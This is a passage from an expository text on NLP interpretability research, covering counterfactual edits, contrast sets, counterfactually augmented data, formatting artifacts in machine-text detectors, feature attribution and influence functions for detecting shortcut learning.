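*CEBaB* (Abraham, D'Oosterlinck et al., 2022) applies this definition to all labels at once. Suppose a model gives "entailment" a probability of 0.95 for the premise "Students are inside of a lecture hall" and the hypothesis "Students are indoors". If rewording the hypothesis as "Students are not outdoors" lowers that probability to 0.60, the effect is −0.35. The model still answers "entailment", so a count of changed answers would miss this effect.

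A researcher can run the same model on the original input and the edited one, and see how the output differs. In medicine, a patient either takes a drug or does not, so nobody can observe how the same patient's illness would have gone in the other case. *Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing* (Feder, Keith and colleagues, 2021) calls this the fundamental problem of causal inference. Medical researchers have to compare groups of patients and assume that the groups are otherwise alike.

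If a model chooses its words partly at random, one run per input is not enough to measure an edit's effect. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) ran each question ten times with a cue and ten times without. With ten runs, the standard error of an answer's frequency can be as high as 16 percentage points, so the test can detect only large effects on a single question.

The right text to compare with the original is the true counterfactual, in which only one property differs, but *Causal Proxy Models for Concept-Based Model Explanations* (2022) points out that this text is never available. Someone has to write an approximation, and it's often unclear what should change. Feder and colleagues give the example of converting a text from American to British English, where "colors" should become "colours" but it's harder to say whether "congress" should become "parliament".

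The size of an effect also depends on the rest of the input. *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models* (Matton, Picard and colleagues, 2026) analyses a model that has learned the statistics of its training data perfectly. The paper assumes that, among examples with the same label, the shortcut feature is independent of the content that matters, so changing the feature multiplies the odds of a label by the same factor in every example.

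Suppose such a model reads biographies and decides whether each person is a nurse or a surgeon. In its training data, 80% of the nurses and 20% of the surgeons were women. Changing a man's biography into a woman's multiplies the odds of "nurse" by 16. If the job description fits both occupations equally well, the probability of "nurse" rises from 0.2 to 0.8. If the job description alone makes "nurse" 99.9% likely, the probability rises only from 0.996 to 0.9997. The model uses gender in the same way both times, but gender changes its answer only in the first case. The change in odds therefore better measures how strongly a model uses a cue, while the change in probability better measures how much the cue mattered to one prediction.

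This calculation requires an ideal edit, which changes every sign of the person's gender, leaves the job description unchanged and produces a text that could have occurred in the training data. Matton and colleagues also use such edits to remove shortcuts from a model's answers. They run the model on one version of the text for each value of the cue and average the predictions. For the ambiguous biography, the simple average is 0.5, whichever gender the original had.

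### Edits that should and should not change the answer

A large change in a model's prediction after an edit can be correct. In an example from Abraham and colleagues, the review "Excellent lobster and decor, but rude waiter" has an overall rating of four stars. When the review is edited to describe the lobster as terrible, the rating drops to two, and a good model's prediction should drop too. Their dataset has 2,299 restaurant reviews with edits by crowdworkers. Five people rated each version, so researchers can compare the change in a model's output with the change in human ratings.

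Feder and colleagues distinguish invariance tests, which change something that should not affect the label, from sensitivity tests, which make a small change that should reverse it. The table shows one of each. Both original pairs come from SNLI, and the edit in the second row comes from *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data* (Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton, 2019).

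| Test | Premise | Original hypothesis | Edited hypothesis | Correct label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invariance | Students are inside of a lecture hall. | Students are indoors. | Students are not outdoors. | Entailment both times |
| Sensitivity | An older man with glasses raises his eyebrows in surprise. | The man has no glasses. | The man wears glasses. | Contradiction, then entailment |

The invariance test adds a negation without changing the label. A model that uses negation as a sign of contradiction will assign a lower probability to "entailment" and may change its answer.

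The sensitivity test can't detect that shortcut, because the edit removes "no" along with the contradiction. A model that relies on "no" would also stop answering "contradiction". To detect the shortcut, a researcher could keep the original hypothesis and change the premise so that the man has no glasses, as in the earlier example of the deserted park. Elazar and colleagues ran sensitivity tests of this sort when they replaced premises with randomly drawn ones.

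Neither kind of test is enough alone. For example, a model that gives the same answer to every input passes every invariance test. *Estimating the Causal Effects of Natural Logic Features in Neural NLI Models* (2023) therefore measures the effects of both label-relevant and label-irrelevant changes.

### Contrast sets

Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, turned sensitivity tests into a standard way of building test data. They recommend that the experts who made a dataset take examples from its test set and edit each one slightly, usually so that the correct label changes. The original and its edited versions form a contrast set. The experts make the edits without checking a model's answers, so that the edits do not target one model's weaknesses.

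The researchers did this for ten datasets, with up to about 1,000 edited examples each. An edit took one to three minutes for most of them. They then tested models that were at or near the state of the art at the time, and measured consistency, the share of contrast sets in which a model got every version right, including the original. These are five of the results:

| Dataset | Task | Original examples | Edited examples | Consistency |
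|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb | Judging film reviews | 93.8% | 84.2% | 77.8% |
| BoolQ | Answering yes/no questions about a passage | 86.1% | 71.1% | 59.0% |
| NLVR2 | Judging whether a sentence is true of two images | 76.4% | 61.1% | 30.1% |
| DROP | Answering questions that need counting or arithmetic | 79.9% (F1) | 54.2% (F1) | 39.0% |
| UD English | Deciding which word a phrase belongs to | 64.7% | 46.0% | 17.3% |

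The edited examples were not much harder for people. For four of the datasets, the researchers tested themselves on examples that other members of the team had edited, and they scored 0.4 to 6.8 points lower than on the original examples.

Consistency can reveal more than the two accuracies do. In the UD English sentence "They demanded talks with local US commanders", the last phrase belongs to "talks". In the edited version, "They demanded talks with great urgency", it belongs to "demanded". If the parser's errors on the two versions were unrelated, it would get both right in about 30% of pairs (0.647 × 0.460). It got both right in only 17.3%. A parser that always made the same choice after "demanded talks with" would get exactly one of these two versions right. The low figure suggests that this parser often did something similar, which is also how Gardner, Basmova and colleagues explain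 it.

If a model fails on an edited example, its rule is wrong somewhere near the original, but the failure doesn't identify the cue responsible. Success is weaker evidence, because nobody can write every possible edit. "Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets" therefore describes contrast sets as having only "negative predictive power".

### Counterfactually augmented data

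Kaushik and colleagues collected edits mainly to improve training. They paid crowdworkers to revise about 2,400 film reviews so that the opposite label applied, keeping the text coherent and making no unnecessary changes. For about 2,300 SNLI pairs, workers wrote new premises and new hypotheses for each of the other two labels, changing only one sentence of the pair at a time. Three other workers checked each new pair.

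A simple word-based classifier trained on 1,707 original reviews got 80.0% of original test reviews right but only 51.0% of revised ones. It had learned to associate words such as "romantic" with praise and "horror" with criticism. Workers left these words in place when they reversed the opinion, so adding the revised reviews to the training data broke the association. A classifier trained on both sets scored 83.7% on original reviews and 87.3% on revised ones. BERT, trained on the original reviews alone, dropped much less, from 87.4% on original reviews to 82.2% on revised ones.

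On NLI, BERT trained on all of SNLI scored 90.4% on original pairs, 74.3% on pairs with revised hypotheses and 54.3% on pairs with revised premises. The last score is low, but it is evidence that BERT used the premise, because a model that ignored premises and had the same original accuracy would score only about 5% on those pairs. Each hypothesis appears with two new premises, one for each label that the original pair did not have. A model that ignored premises would repeat its original answer for both new pairs. If that answer was correct for the original pair, it would be wrong for both new pairs, and if it was incorrect, it would be right for one of them.

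Results from a model that Kaushik and colleagues trained on hypotheses alone confirm this reasoning. The model got 69.0% of the original pairs right, so it should have scored about 15.5%, half of the remaining 31%, with the revised premises. It scored 15.4%.

The same model scored 53.2% on the revised hypotheses, well above the majority baseline of 34.6%. The workers' new hypotheses therefore contained many of the old cues. For example, "no" was among the ten words workers inserted most often when turning an entailment into a contradiction. BERT may have used shortcuts to get some of these pairs right, so its higher score on revised hypotheses than on revised premises does not show that it understood them better.

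### How an edit can mislead

An edited example may not have the intended label. In one of Kaushik and colleagues' examples, the premise contains the phrase "lady with a baby and four other children". A worker changed the hypothesis from "The lady has three children" to "The lady has many children", with the label "entailment". But the children may not be hers, so a model that answers "neutral" could be right.

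An edit may also change several things at once. *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) studies reward models, which score a chatbot's responses as a substitute for human judgement. In its experiments, GPT-4o rewrote texts to change their sentiment, and nearly always corrected typing errors too. If a reward model penalises typing errors, comparing the original with the rewrite will mix up the effects of sentiment and of these corrections.

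Reber and colleagues rewrite the text twice, first to change its sentiment and then to restore it, and compare the two rewrites. Suppose a negative review with typing errors scores 1.0, its positive rewrite scores 1.8, and a negative rewrite of that version scores 1.3. The difference between the original and the first rewrite is 0.8, but this includes the effect of correcting the errors. The difference between the two rewrites, neither of which has errors, is 0.5. They prove that this method gives the right average effect if such side changes do not depend on the direction of the rewrite and if their effect on the score adds to the effect of the rest of the text. For a single text, the side changes in the two rewrites may differ and fail to cancel.

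A small edit may not fully remove a cue. For their automatic edits, Ravuru and Srivastava told GPT-4o not to replace a cue with a synonym, even if that meant changing more of the sentence than necessary.

Edited text may also be unnatural, and this, rather than the missing cue, may change the model's prediction. BERT learned to distinguish revised from original film reviews with 77.3% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. For the SNLI pairs, its accuracy was no more than 3 percentage points above that of always choosing the more common answer. The positions edited by the two workers who revised each film review overlapped by only about 26% on average, so the two edits may affect a model's prediction differently.

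Finally, edits can introduce new artifacts. In *Competency Problems*, Gardner and colleagues define a word's edit sensitivity, s, as the probability that the label changed during editing, given that the edited text contains the word. Suppose a word was in positive examples a fraction p of the time and remains in place during editing. If label changes are independent of the original label, the word's new share of positive examples is:

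new share = p(1 − s) + (1 − p)s

If half of the edits change the label (s = 0.5), the new share is 0.5 whatever p was, so the edited examples have no bias for that word. If every edit changes the label (s = 1), the new share is 1 − p, so a word that appeared in positive examples 70% of the time now appears in them 30% of the time. Gardner and colleagues therefore recommend changing the label in about half of all edits. They treat this as a guideline because their proof assumes that edits to different words are independent, which they accept is unrealistic when people make the edits.

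The edited examples in two of the 2020 contrast sets have been checked for artifacts. For BoolQ, the median edit sensitivity, which measures how often edits change the label, was 0.429. This is close to the ideal, and almost no word in the edited questions had a detectable artifact. For IMDb, every edit reversed the label, so the sensitivity was 1, and the edited reviews had about as many artifacts as the originals. Words that the editors left alone would now be associated with the opposite label, while praise that they inserted would still be associated with positive labels.

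### Edits that change no words

*Measuring Artifact Reliance in Machine-Generated Text Detectors* (Voznyuk and Grabovoy, 2026) avoids most of these problems by changing only a document's formatting. It studies detectors that decide whether a person or a language model wrote a scientific text.

Three of their ten datasets contain abstracts from the preprint server arXiv. The human abstracts kept the line breaks of their source files, with a median line length of 76 characters, while the machine-written ones were usually long blocks. In two of the three datasets, every human abstract contained a double space, compared with about 2% of the machine-written ones. On one of those two datasets, a classifier that used only the rates of line breaks, repeated spaces, curly quotation marks and long dashes had an AUROC of 0.996.

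Some models can't use most of this cue. DeBERTa's tokenizer, the program that splits text into units for the model, merges repeated spaces and discards line breaks. When Voznyuk and Grabovoy trained detectors on that dataset, DeBERTa reached an F1 of 0.687, while RoBERTa, whose tokenizer preserves the spaces and breaks, reached 0.996.

To test whether a detector relies on formatting, the researchers give a machine-written document the formatting typical of human-written documents in the same dataset. A program checks that the letters and digits are unchanged, so the words are still machine-written.

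But a detector might change its classification after any reformatting. The researchers therefore also make a placebo edit, which changes the formatting but leaves a cue that indicates the same label as before. Here, the placebo edit gives the document formatting typical of machine-written documents.

Let T be the set of machine-written documents that the detector originally identifies correctly. The Artifact Reliance Score (ARS) is:

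ARS = (number of documents in T that the detector labels "human" after the edit) / (number of documents in T)

The net score is the fraction of the detector's correct decisions that human formatting reverses, minus the fraction that the placebo edit reverses. A net score of 0.5 means that the first fraction is 50 percentage points higher than the second.

A second measure uses all the machine-written documents. Let s(x) be the score between 0 and 1 that the detector gives document x for being machine-written, and let x_H and x_M be the document with human and machine formatting. The unconditioned shift is the average drop in score after the edit minus the average drop after the placebo:

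shift = mean of [s(x) − s(x_H)] − mean of [s(x) − s(x_M)] = mean of [s(x_M) − s(x_H)]

The original score cancels out. As in Reber and colleagues' method, the comparison is between two edited texts.

### Results for three detectors

Voznyuk and Grabovoy tested three public detectors on 500 machine-written documents from each dataset. They had not trained any of them on these data. One detector came with HC3, a collection of human and ChatGPT answers. OpenAI built another to recognise text by GPT-2. The third, RADAR, had trained against a program that paraphrases machine-written text to avoid detection. Each cell gives the net ARS, followed by the shift:

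| Dataset | HC3 detector | GPT-2 detector | RADAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| arXiv abstracts (SemEval-2024) | 0.453 / 0.200 | 0.343 / 0.137 | 0.177 / −0.006 |
| arXiv abstracts (M4) | 0.579 / 0.267 | 0.230 / 0.121 | 0.054 / −0.019 |
| arXiv abstracts (COLING-2025) | 0.423 / 0.207 | 0.347 / 0.138 | 0.115 / 0.013 |
| Paper introductions (IDMGSP) | −0.339 / −0.171 | −0.005 / −0.005 | 0.035 / 0.046 |
| Computer science abstracts (CHEAT) | −0.016 / −0.010 | 0.004 / 0.000 | 0.000 / 0.001 |

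On the arXiv abstracts, human formatting reversed a net 42% to 58% of the HC3 detector's correct decisions. The paper's abstract reports a different measure, the shift in the detector's score, which was 20% to 27%.

The ARS can exaggerate a detector's reliance on formatting because it covers only correct decisions. The HC3 detector identified only 32% to 44% of the machine-written arXiv abstracts, so its ARS leaves out the rest. Suppose a detector receives 500 machine-written documents without line breaks. It labels 100 of them "machine" regardless of formatting, another 100 "machine" only if they have no line breaks, and the other 300 "human" regardless of formatting. Adding line breaks reverses 100 of its 200 correct decisions, so the ARS is 0.5. But formatting determines the label for only 100 of the 500 documents, or 20%.

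Voznyuk and Grabovoy give a further reason for using the shift in score as their main measure. A detector that relies on line breaks will tend to misclassify any machine-written documents that already have them, so the documents it gets right will mostly be ones without breaks, which the edit changes the most. However, the shift can be small for a document that already scores close to 0, because its score has little room to fall.

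They conclude from RADAR's small average shifts that it does not rely on formatting. This may be too strong. RADAR correctly identified 113 of the 500 SemEval-2024 abstracts, and human formatting reversed about 20 more of those decisions than the placebo did. These documents may have been so close to the threshold that a tiny change was enough to reverse the decision. But the average shift would also be near zero if formatting lowered the scores of some documents and raised those of others.

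### When the cue reverses

In IDMGSP, the association is reversed. About 24% of the machine-written introductions contain line breaks, and none of the human ones do. If the HC3 detector treats line breaks as a sign of a human author, the placebo (machine formatting) should reverse more decisions than the main edit (human formatting), because the placebo adds line breaks. It did, reversing 41.8% of the detector's correct decisions, compared with 7.9% for the main edit. The shift was also negative, at −0.171, so the reversal is not just a result of selecting correct decisions. On CHEAT, where human and machine-written abstracts have almost the same formatting, the shift was close to zero.

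These results show that line breaks affect the HC3 detector's verdicts, but they don't show why. The detector may have learned to associate line breaks with human writing, or any disruption to a text's layout may push it towards "human", its verdict for more than 95% of human documents. When the researchers gave human documents machine formatting, no detector changed more than 2% of its correct decisions, which fits either explanation.

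The placebo, which applies machine formatting, cannot show whether the detector reacts to line breaks specifically or to layout changes in general, because it is often a smaller edit than applying human formatting. Most machine-written arXiv abstracts already have few line breaks, so machine formatting changes them little, while human formatting adds a break about every 76 characters. A better control would be a change as large as the human formatting but typical of neither group, such as a tab before every sentence. If tabs also made the detector classify the abstracts as human, its reaction to line breaks would be part of a general sensitivity to layout.

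## What do attribution methods reveal about a single prediction?

Researchers can test a cue by editing it only if they already suspect it. Feature attribution methods score every part of an input by its contribution to one prediction, so they might also reveal cues that nobody had thought of. But different methods can score the same word very differently. *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (Bastings, Ebert and colleagues, 2021) applied four common methods to BERT's prediction for a sentence from a film review. One method gave the word "eastwood" the highest score in the sentence, two gave it the lowest, and the fourth gave it a middling score. A researcher could learn little from these scores about whether BERT relied on actors' names.

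### Three ways to score a word

The simplest method, leave-one-out, removes one word and measures how far the probability of the predicted label falls:

score(i) = p(label | input) − p(label | input without word i)

Gradient-based methods don't remove anything. A language model turns each token (a word or part of a word) into an embedding, which is a list of numbers. The gradient measures how fast the model's output for a label, f, changes as each of these numbers changes. Gradient times input multiplies each number by its gradient and adds up the products:

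score(i) = ∇ᵢf(x) · xᵢ

Here x is the whole input and xᵢ is the embedding of token i. The score estimates how much the output would fall if the embedding shrank to zero, assuming the gradient stayed constant. That assumption often fails. When a model is very confident, the gradient can be close to zero even for the word that made it confident.

*Integrated gradients*, which *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017) introduced, addresses this problem. It averages the gradient along a straight line from a baseline x′, an input meant to carry no information, to the real input:

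score(i) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∇ᵢf(x′ + α(x − x′)) dα

For text, the baseline can be a set of all-zero embeddings. The number α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the real input, and in practice researchers average over perhaps 50 or 100 points in between. The token scores add up to f(x) − f(x′), a property called completeness.

To see how the methods differ, suppose a model is given the hypothesis "Nobody is sleeping", and its output f for "contradiction" depends only on "nobody" and "sleeping", both of which are cues for contradiction in SNLI. Let a be 1 if "nobody" is present and 0 if it is absent, and define b the same way for "sleeping". In one version of the model, either word is enough for an output of 1, so f = a + b − ab. In the other, both words are necessary, so f = ab. Both versions output 1 for this hypothesis and 0 if neither word is present.

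| Invented model | Leave-one-out, each word | Gradient times input, each word | Integrated gradients, each word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either word is enough | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Both words are necessary | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |

If either "nobody" or "sleeping" is enough to produce the prediction, removing one changes nothing because the other is still there. Leave-one-out therefore gives both words a score of zero, although together they fully determine the output. The gradient for "nobody" is 1 − b, where b is 1 when "sleeping" is present and 0 when it is absent, so this gradient is also zero when "sleeping" is present. Along the path from the baseline to the input, the gradient falls steadily from 1 to 0. Integrated gradients averages it over that path and gives each word 0.5.

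If both words are necessary, the gradient rises from 0 to 1 along the path, and the average is again 0.5. Integrated gradients detects both cues in both models but cannot distinguish the two rules, whereas removing the words one at a time and then together would.

### A high score on "nobody"

Suppose the premise describes two men playing chess in a park, the hypothesis is "Nobody is in the park", and "nobody" gets a high score for the answer "contradiction". The word should contribute to that answer, because without it the hypothesis no longer denies that anyone is in the park. It could get the same leave-one-out score in a model that interprets both sentences correctly and in one that answers "contradiction" whenever "nobody" appears.

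The scores of the other words help a little. The second model ignores the premise, so every premise word would get a leave-one-out score of zero. But redundancy could also produce zeros, since "men" and "playing" each imply that someone is there. The deserted-park edit described earlier is a better test.

### Planted shortcuts in text

Researchers can't check whether attribution scores are right unless they know which words the model used. Asking people which words matter doesn't help, because a model can reach the same answer from different words. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a review of these methods, therefore stresses the value of planting shortcuts. Researchers add a cue to the training data, confirm that the model relies on it, and check whether an attribution method ranks the cue near the top.

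Bastings and colleagues added examples containing invented tokens to two datasets of film reviews and one of toxic comments, making each training set 20% larger. In the simplest version, a single token determined the label. In the second, the token did so only if another token was also present. In the third, the order of two tokens determined the label.

BERT and an LSTM trained on these data got at least 99.7% of new examples with the shortcut right. Models trained on the original data got only 50% right, so nothing else in the text could have produced the high scores. The researchers then measured precision, the share of the planted tokens that a method ranked at the top. For a shortcut with two tokens, for example, they looked at the top two places. The table gives the lowest and highest precision across the nine combinations of dataset and shortcut:

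| Method | BERT | LSTM |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the gradient vector | 0.87–1.00 | 0.37–1.00 |
| Mean of the numbers in the gradient vector | 0.38–0.45 | 0.20–0.60 |
| Gradient times input | 0.29–0.59 | 0.35–1.00 |
| Integrated gradients, zero baseline | 0.29–0.59 | 0.67–1.00 |
| Integrated gradients, placeholder token as baseline | 0.47–0.99 | 0.71–1.00 |
| LIME, 3,000 altered copies | 0.59–1.00 | 0.66–1.00 |

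LIME masks random words in many copies of the input and fits a simple linear model to the classifier's predictions for them.

No method was best for both models. The length of the gradient vector worked very well for BERT, but for the LSTM its precision was only about 0.5 on most of the two-token shortcuts. Using the mean of the gradient's numbers instead of its length reduced precision for BERT from nearly 1 to about 0.4, probably because positive and negative numbers cancel out in a mean. A method could also do much worse on a harder shortcut than on a simple one. On the longer film reviews, gradient times input had a precision of 1.00 for the LSTM's single-token shortcut but 0.35 when a second token had to be present.

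The good result for BERT has limitations. A score based on a vector's length is never negative, so it doesn't show which label a token favours. Every test example contained a cue that the model used, so the experiment could not show how often a method highlights a cue that the model ignores. Bastings and colleagues also trained each model only once.

Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2022), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, used a stricter way of planting cues. They gave 12,000 beer reviews random labels, so that nothing in the original text could predict them. They then replaced every article ("a", "an" or "the") with "the" in reviews labeled positive and with "a" in reviews labeled negative. Any model that did much better than 50% had to be using the articles.

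They tested attention, which gives each word a weight when a model combines the words into a summary of the text. Many researchers have read these weights as explanations. An LSTM with attention reached over 97% accuracy, but the articles received only 8.6% of the attention, barely more than their 7.9% share of the words. Across 11 training runs, the articles' average share of the attention was 10.3%. The share may be low because the LSTM passes information between neighbouring words before it applies attention, so a high weight on "beer" may partly reflect the article in front of it.

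In a second experiment, only the articles in one half of each review matched the label. When the matching articles were in the second half, they received 12.0% of the attention on average, while the uninformative articles in the first half received 12.6%. These weights would have given a user no reason to suspect one group more than the other.

Zhou and colleagues also tested rationale models, which select some words and classify the text from those words alone. In the first experiment, all but one of these models selected the articles almost perfectly; the exception mostly selected the first few words of each review. In the second experiment, the models also selected some of the useless articles. Their design guarantees that only the selected words can affect the prediction, but not that all of them do.

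Zhou and colleagues also tested five methods on images, using classifiers that had to rely on a planted change such as a watermark. None of the methods consistently assigned nearly all of the score to the changed area. The best was SHAP, which averages a feature's contribution over different combinations of the other features. It assigned the changed area 69% of the score on average when that area covered 40% of the image. The methods often detected the presence of a watermark better than its absence, even when the absence determined the prediction. Zhou and colleagues recommend that developers try their chosen method on models that are certain to use a known cue before using it to explain a real model.

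### Cues that the user does not suspect

In these tests, the researchers knew which cue to look for. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, studied cases where the user doesn't know the cue. All their results are for images. They trained classifiers on X-rays of hands and knees and on photos of dogs, and added a text tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background to the images of one class. They counted a model as relying on the cue if adding it to other images made the model assign more than 85% of them to that class. They also trained normal models for comparison, and for these the figure was below 10%.

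Researchers measured how closely each attribution map resembled an ideal map that highlights only the planted cue, on a scale where 1 means identical. For the tag on hand X-rays, four gradient-based methods scored between 0.65 and 0.81 when the model relied on the tag, and between 0.46 and 0.61 when it ignored the tag. For the dog photos, the plain gradient scored 0.71 with the model that relied on the tag and 0.76 with the normal model. A user who saw the tag highlighted would have had no good reason to conclude that the model was using it.

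The blur was harder to detect than the tag or the stripes, even for someone looking for it. When the researchers explained predictions for images without the tag or stripes, the maps did not show that a model relied on either feature.

They also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier, on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). Some of the participants knew about the possible cues and others did not. The table gives the median ratings for a classifier that relied on a planted cue:

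| Explanation shown | Participants not told about the cues | Participants told about the cues |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 |
| Gradient-based map | 3 | 3 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 |
| Importance of named concepts | 3 | 2 |

The explanations made people somewhat more cautious, but only the group that knew about the cues and saw scores for predefined concepts, including the cue itself, clearly rejected the model.

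*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) offers a more optimistic view, arguing that some explanations may detect unknown cues. It proposes evaluating explanations by comparing those from models that rely on a cue with those from models that don't. A difference between the two shows that the explanations contain useful information, but a user with only one model can't make this comparison.

*Which Modality Decides?* (2026) studies classifiers that receive both an image and a text. It measures how much each contributed to a prediction and compares the result with the same model's other predictions. In one test, the text dominated at 71.7%, but after the researchers planted a hospital marker, the image dominated at 77.7%. At one threshold for flagging a prediction as unusual, the method detected 81.0% of predictions that depended on a text shortcut, with false-positive rates of 4.4% and 6.7%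 on the two datasets. Each test group had only 10 or 15 inputs before filtering. The method also assumes that shortcuts are unusual, so it might miss predictions that depend on a cue in a dataset like SNLI, where cues are common.

### Influence functions

Training-data attribution estimates how individual training examples affect a prediction. The most direct test is to delete one example, retrain the model and see how the prediction changes, but doing this for every example would take too long. *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) adapted a method from statistics that approximates the change without retraining.

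Let θ be the model's parameters and L(z, θ) its loss on an example z. Training on n examples finds the parameters with the lowest average loss. The influence function describes what would happen to the loss on a test example if training gave z slightly more weight:

influence(z, test) = −∇L(test)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

The two gradients describe how each example's loss changes with the parameters. H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the average training loss, and it describes how quickly that loss rises as the parameters move away from their trained values in each direction. Deleting z reduces its weight by 1/n, so the estimated change in the test loss is −1/n times the influence.

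Suppose a model has one parameter, which it predicts for every example, and its loss is half the squared error. Training then sets the parameter to the mean of the data. If ten values have a mean of 5 and one of them is 14, deleting that value lowers the mean to 4, a change of −1. The loss gradient for this value is 5 − 14 = −9 and the second derivative is 1, so the formula gives an estimated change of −9/10 = −0.9. The estimate is close because deleting one example of ten is a fairly small change.

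For a neural network, H is too large to compute and invert, so Koh and Liang approximate the product of its inverse and a gradient. The theory also assumes that the loss has a single lowest point and that training has reached it. Neither condition holds for a model like BERT, so researchers add a small constant, called a damping term, to make H invertible. When Koh and Liang deleted training examples and retrained a simple classifier of handwritten digits, the estimates closely matched the actual changes, but this does not show that they would be as accurate for a large language model.

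### Lexical overlap in influential examples

Han, Wallace and Tsvetkov (2020), in *Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions*, tested influence functions on BERT. To reduce the computation, they used only 10,000 training examples and trained only the last four of BERT's twelve layers, plus the layer that outputs the label. Scoring all the training examples for one test input still took about ten minutes on a graphics processor.

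They checked the scores by deleting the 10% of examples that most supported a prediction and retraining. For NLI, the model's confidence in its original prediction fell by 11.6% on average, while deleting a random 10% had almost no effect. This supports the ranking for groups of about 1,000 examples, but it is weaker evidence that any one highly ranked example mattered.

In one test, BERT correctly judged that "The manager was encouraged by the secretary" entails "The secretary encouraged the manager". The training examples that most influenced this prediction included a pair whose premise and hypothesis were both "Because you're having fun." In other influential pairs, the two sentences also shared many words, which suggested that BERT was relying on word overlap instead of its knowledge of the passive voice. Scores for individual words in the test input could hardly have revealed this,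 because overlap is a relation between the two sentences.

Han and colleagues turned this observation into a measure for single predictions. For each test input, they fitted a quadratic curve to the influence and word overlap of all training examples. A large positive coefficient on the squared term means that the examples with the strongest influence, for or against the prediction, tend to have high overlap. The average coefficient was 0.0033 for inputs from HANS, the test set built to expose the overlap rule, and 0.00065 for ordinary MNLI inputs. The researchers conclude that BERT relied less on overlap for the ordinary inputs.

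This difference has a simpler explanation. Every HANS hypothesis consists entirely of words from its premise, so if training examples mainly influence predictions for similar inputs, high-overlap examples will be influential for HANS whatever rule the model follows. The coefficient was also nearly the same for the HANS inputs that BERT labeled entailment (0.00328) as for those it labeled non-entailment (0.00330), though a model following the overlap rule would always answer "entailment". The measure may show that BERT detected the overlap, but it does not show that the overlap determined its answer. Han and colleagues say that finding an artifact in influential examples is necessary but not sufficient for concluding that the model exploited it.

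### Combining the two kinds of attribution

A user given only a list of influential training examples has to guess what they have in common. Pezeshkpour and colleagues therefore combined instance and feature attribution. Their method, training-feature attribution, finds the training examples that influenced a prediction and then scores the words in those examples. One version takes the gradient of an example's influence with respect to its own words. Influence functions require a lot of computation, so they used substitutes that require less, including the similarity between the model's internal representations of two texts.

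They tested the combination on the film reviews with numerical ratings, where inverting the rating had flipped 34 of 100 predictions. For each review, they checked whether a number from 1 to 10 was among the top five words:

| Method | Reviews with a number in the top five |
|---|---|
| Influential training examples alone | 0% |
| Gradient | 64% |
| Integrated gradients | 78% |
| Six combined methods | 48%–99% |

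The best combined method found a number in 99% of the reviews, but the worst found one less often than the plain gradient did. These percentages don't measure how accurately the methods explain single predictions. Removing the rating changed only 9 of the 100 labels, so a method that ranks the rating highly in 99 reviews doesn't show which labels depended on it. The test does show that the methods can find an artifact, which was the researchers' aim.

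The test for word overlap in HANS was whether the top-ranked word in the influential training examples appeared in both the premise and the hypothesis. It did for 38% to 81% of the test inputs with the combined methods, compared with 17% for random choice.

The combined methods also led the researchers to suspect artifacts they had not known about, and editing the inputs provided evidence for them. In a dataset of tweets, the top words for misclassified examples included "@", "!" and "you". Masking these tokens in tweets that contained them changed 10.5%, 7.6% and 13.6% of predictions, respectively, compared with 1.8% for a random token. In BoolQ, a dataset of yes/no questions, the influential examples often had the same form as the test question, such as "Is X the same as Y?" Changing such questions to "Is X different from Y?" should have reversed every answer, but only 23% of the predictions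 changed.

Finally, they asked nine graduate students to find planted artifacts, such as particular adjectives or first names, from explanations of ten misclassified reviews. The students could also try their own inputs on the model:

| Explanation | Artifacts identified | Average tries on the model | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Influential training examples | 3.7% | 6.4 | 8.0 minutes |
| Integrated gradients | 31.6% | 22.1 | 8.2 minutes |
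| Combined method | 47.0% | 28.6 | 10.1 minutes |

The combined method did best, but students who used it also ran the most tests of their own, which may account for part of the difference. They also knew to look for words associated with positive or negative labels, and Adebayo and colleagues had found that people did poorly without such a hint. The study had nine participants, so the exact percentages are unreliable.

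### Scoring training examples for shortcuts

Attribution can also connect the word counts discussed earlier to individual examples. Du, Manjunatha and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Interpreting and Mitigating Shortcut Learning Behavior of NLU Models*, ranked the words in a training set by local mutual information with each label, a score that favours frequent words. They called the top 5% of this ranking the head. They used integrated gradients to find the most important words in each training example.

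An example's first score is 1 if either of its two most important words is in the head, and 0 otherwise. The second score compares the example's attributions after one pass through the training data with those at the end of training. It is zero if the predicted label has changed and high if the attributions are similar, because the researchers found that models learn shortcuts early. The example's shortcut degree is the sum of the two scores, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1.

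For BERT trained on MNLI, the most important word was in the head in 25.3% of the training examples. At least one of the top two was in the head in 51.3%, and at least one of the top three in 66.0%. For the fact-checking dataset FEVER, the figures were 10.8%, 26.9% and 31.4%. Du and colleagues conclude that the models rely heavily on words in the head.

These percentages need a comparison with chance. The head contains many punctuation marks and common words, which make up a large part of any text. If 30% of the words in a typical example belonged to the head, choosing words at random would give about 30%, 51% and 66%, very close to the MNLI results. The true share may be lower, but without knowing it we cannot conclude from the percentages that there is a preference for the head.

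The attributions also cover only the last part of the model, which receives BERT's internal representation of each word. BERT has already mixed information from the whole input into these representations, so a high score at "not" may partly reflect other words. Similarly, the highest-scoring word was in the hypothesis for 94.6% of contradictions, but that word's representation could contain information from the premise.

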